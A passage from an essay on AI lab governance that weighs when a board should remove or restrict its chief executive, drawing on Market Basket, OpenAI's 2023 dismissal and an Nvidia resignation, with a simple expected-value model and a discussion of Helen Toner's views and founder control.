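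The 2014 board failed even though it gave a good reason for acting against Demoulas: he had not provided information or met directors who asked to see him. The owners of most of the shares also supported the board both times. The bigger differences in 2025 were that the directors had an investigation to cite and people ready to run the stores, and that most of the likely organisers of a walkout were already suspended. This is only one company, though, and its workers had no outside offer to hire all of them, as OpenAI's staff had from Microsoft.

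A written record is the easiest part for a lab to copy, and an inquiry will already have produced most of it. Without one, directors who distrust a chief executive for many small reasons struggle to explain themselves. During the 2023 negotiations, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views of Toner. The directors worried that people would think this was the only reason they had dismissed him. If they had been able to publish three documented episodes, they could have accepted the apology for one and still pointed to the other two.

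The successor should read that record and agree to serve before the vote. Weeks before Allegro's directors dismissed Klaassen, they asked Hood whether he would take over, and they appointed him at the same meeting as the dismissal. Klaassen later argued that Hood had voted against him to get his job. To avoid this, a lab's board should choose someone who neither made the accusations nor votes on them. A chief financial officer can reassure investors but probably can't judge a safety test, so a board that appoints one may also need a senior researcher to promise publicly to stay.

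The board should write its public explanation before the meeting and check it with the witnesses whose evidence it uses. Key staff need to hear the reasons from the directors before they hear the chief executive's version. Telling two or three research leaders the evening before the meeting would limit the time for a leak, but they would have little time to think. If they say they will resign, the directors can still choose a milder measure.

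Regulators are less likely than employees to leak the plan. California's attorney general already meets regularly with OpenAI's directors, and a director could describe the problem in advance at one of those meetings. Anthropic's directors would have to be more careful about warning Google or Amazon, because securities law restricts what a listed company may tell selected investors in private. Anthropic would also have to report the chief executive's departure publicly within four business days.

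A publicly announced inquiry can sometimes make a vote to remove the chief executive unnecessary. Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on 8 November 2026, after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive. The board hired outside lawyers on 10 November, and Huang resigned the next day. Nvidia said he had also left the board, named its chief financial officer as interim chief executive and appointed its first chair. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* cites an unnamed person who said the directors had met to discuss removing him. Neither the company's filing nor its press release gives a reason for the resignation, so the case shows how quickly a founder can leave, but not whether a removal he contested would have stood.

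### An illustration: when removal beats restriction

Suppose a board is choosing between restricting its chief executive and trying to remove him. Let R be the value of a removal that holds, C the value of restriction, and F the value of a removal that fails. These values should measure how well the mission is served, not what happens to the share price. If p is the chance that a removal holds, then trying it is worth pR + (1 − p)F on average. This is better than restriction when:

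p > (C − F)/(R − F)

With invented values of 100 for R, 60 for C and 10 for F, the threshold is 50/90, or about 56%. F is low because the directors who failed would probably lose their seats, and the chief executive would return with a friendlier board.

If the directors think that removing the chief executive this week has a 40% chance of holding, the attempt is worth 46, and they should restrict him instead. A month of preparation would raise the chance to 70%, but with a 20% risk that someone leaks the plan and defeats it. The overall chance would then be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and the attempt would be worth 60.4. That is far better than attempting removal this week, but only about as good as restriction.

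The result depends heavily on how well restriction works:

| Value of restriction (C) | Chance of holding that removal needs |
|---|---|
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 56% |
| 80 | 78% |

If the chief executive can evade most restrictions, C might be 40, and even the rushed attempt would be worth making. If the board has its own staff, its own copies of the test logs and control over releases, C might be 80, and the directors should probably leave him in place. If the successor would be so poor that R is below C, removal isn't worth trying even if it is certain to hold.

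The calculation also gives a leak the same value as a failed removal, 10. This may be too pessimistic, because directors who haven't yet voted can say they were only considering their options. If a leak is valued at 30 instead, the value of the prepared attempt is 64.4.

The directors can also restrict the chief executive now, open an inquiry and use the findings to decide about removal later. Everyone knows about the inquiry, so there is less to leak, but the chief executive can prepare too. While Market Basket's directors were becoming suspicious of their chief executive, Demoulas, he had the company pay employees $15 million in bonuses without asking the board, to thank them for their support in 2014.

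### Toner's view and the case for founder control

Toner still describes the 2023 dismissal as a problem of trust. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, she wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent examiners check whether they do what they claim. She doesn't propose finding a more trustworthy chief executive.

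She made a related argument on American public radio in September 2026, just after OpenAI held back a model. In the transcript of WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she called the delay a good decision but said the problem went beyond OpenAI. She argued that every leading lab says it wants to develop AI safely, but that each has a competitor "breathing down their neck" and nobody has a settled science of how to do it. If she is right, a new chief executive would face the same pressure as the old one. The board may still need to remove a chief executive it can't believe, but it would need independent information about the successor's decisions too.

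Supporters of founder control can reply that the founder often understands the technology and the mission better than part-time directors do. A founder with enough votes can also refuse investors who want a faster release, while a hired successor may be easier to pressure. When the people who work with a founder every day want him back, their support is some evidence of good judgement. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, pointing out that its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return.

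Altman has also defended changing his commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling the *New Yorker* that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that AI is a field "where things change extremely quickly". That is a fair point about safety rules written before anyone had built the models they cover, since some of those rules will turn out to be mistaken.

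These are good reasons to let a founder run the company and argue for changing its rules, but much weaker reasons to let him decide what the directors know. Demoulas was an excellent grocer whose employees had once walked out to support him, but his board couldn't get him to bring an executive to a meeting. A founder who thinks a safety rule is out of date can tell the board and show it the test results.
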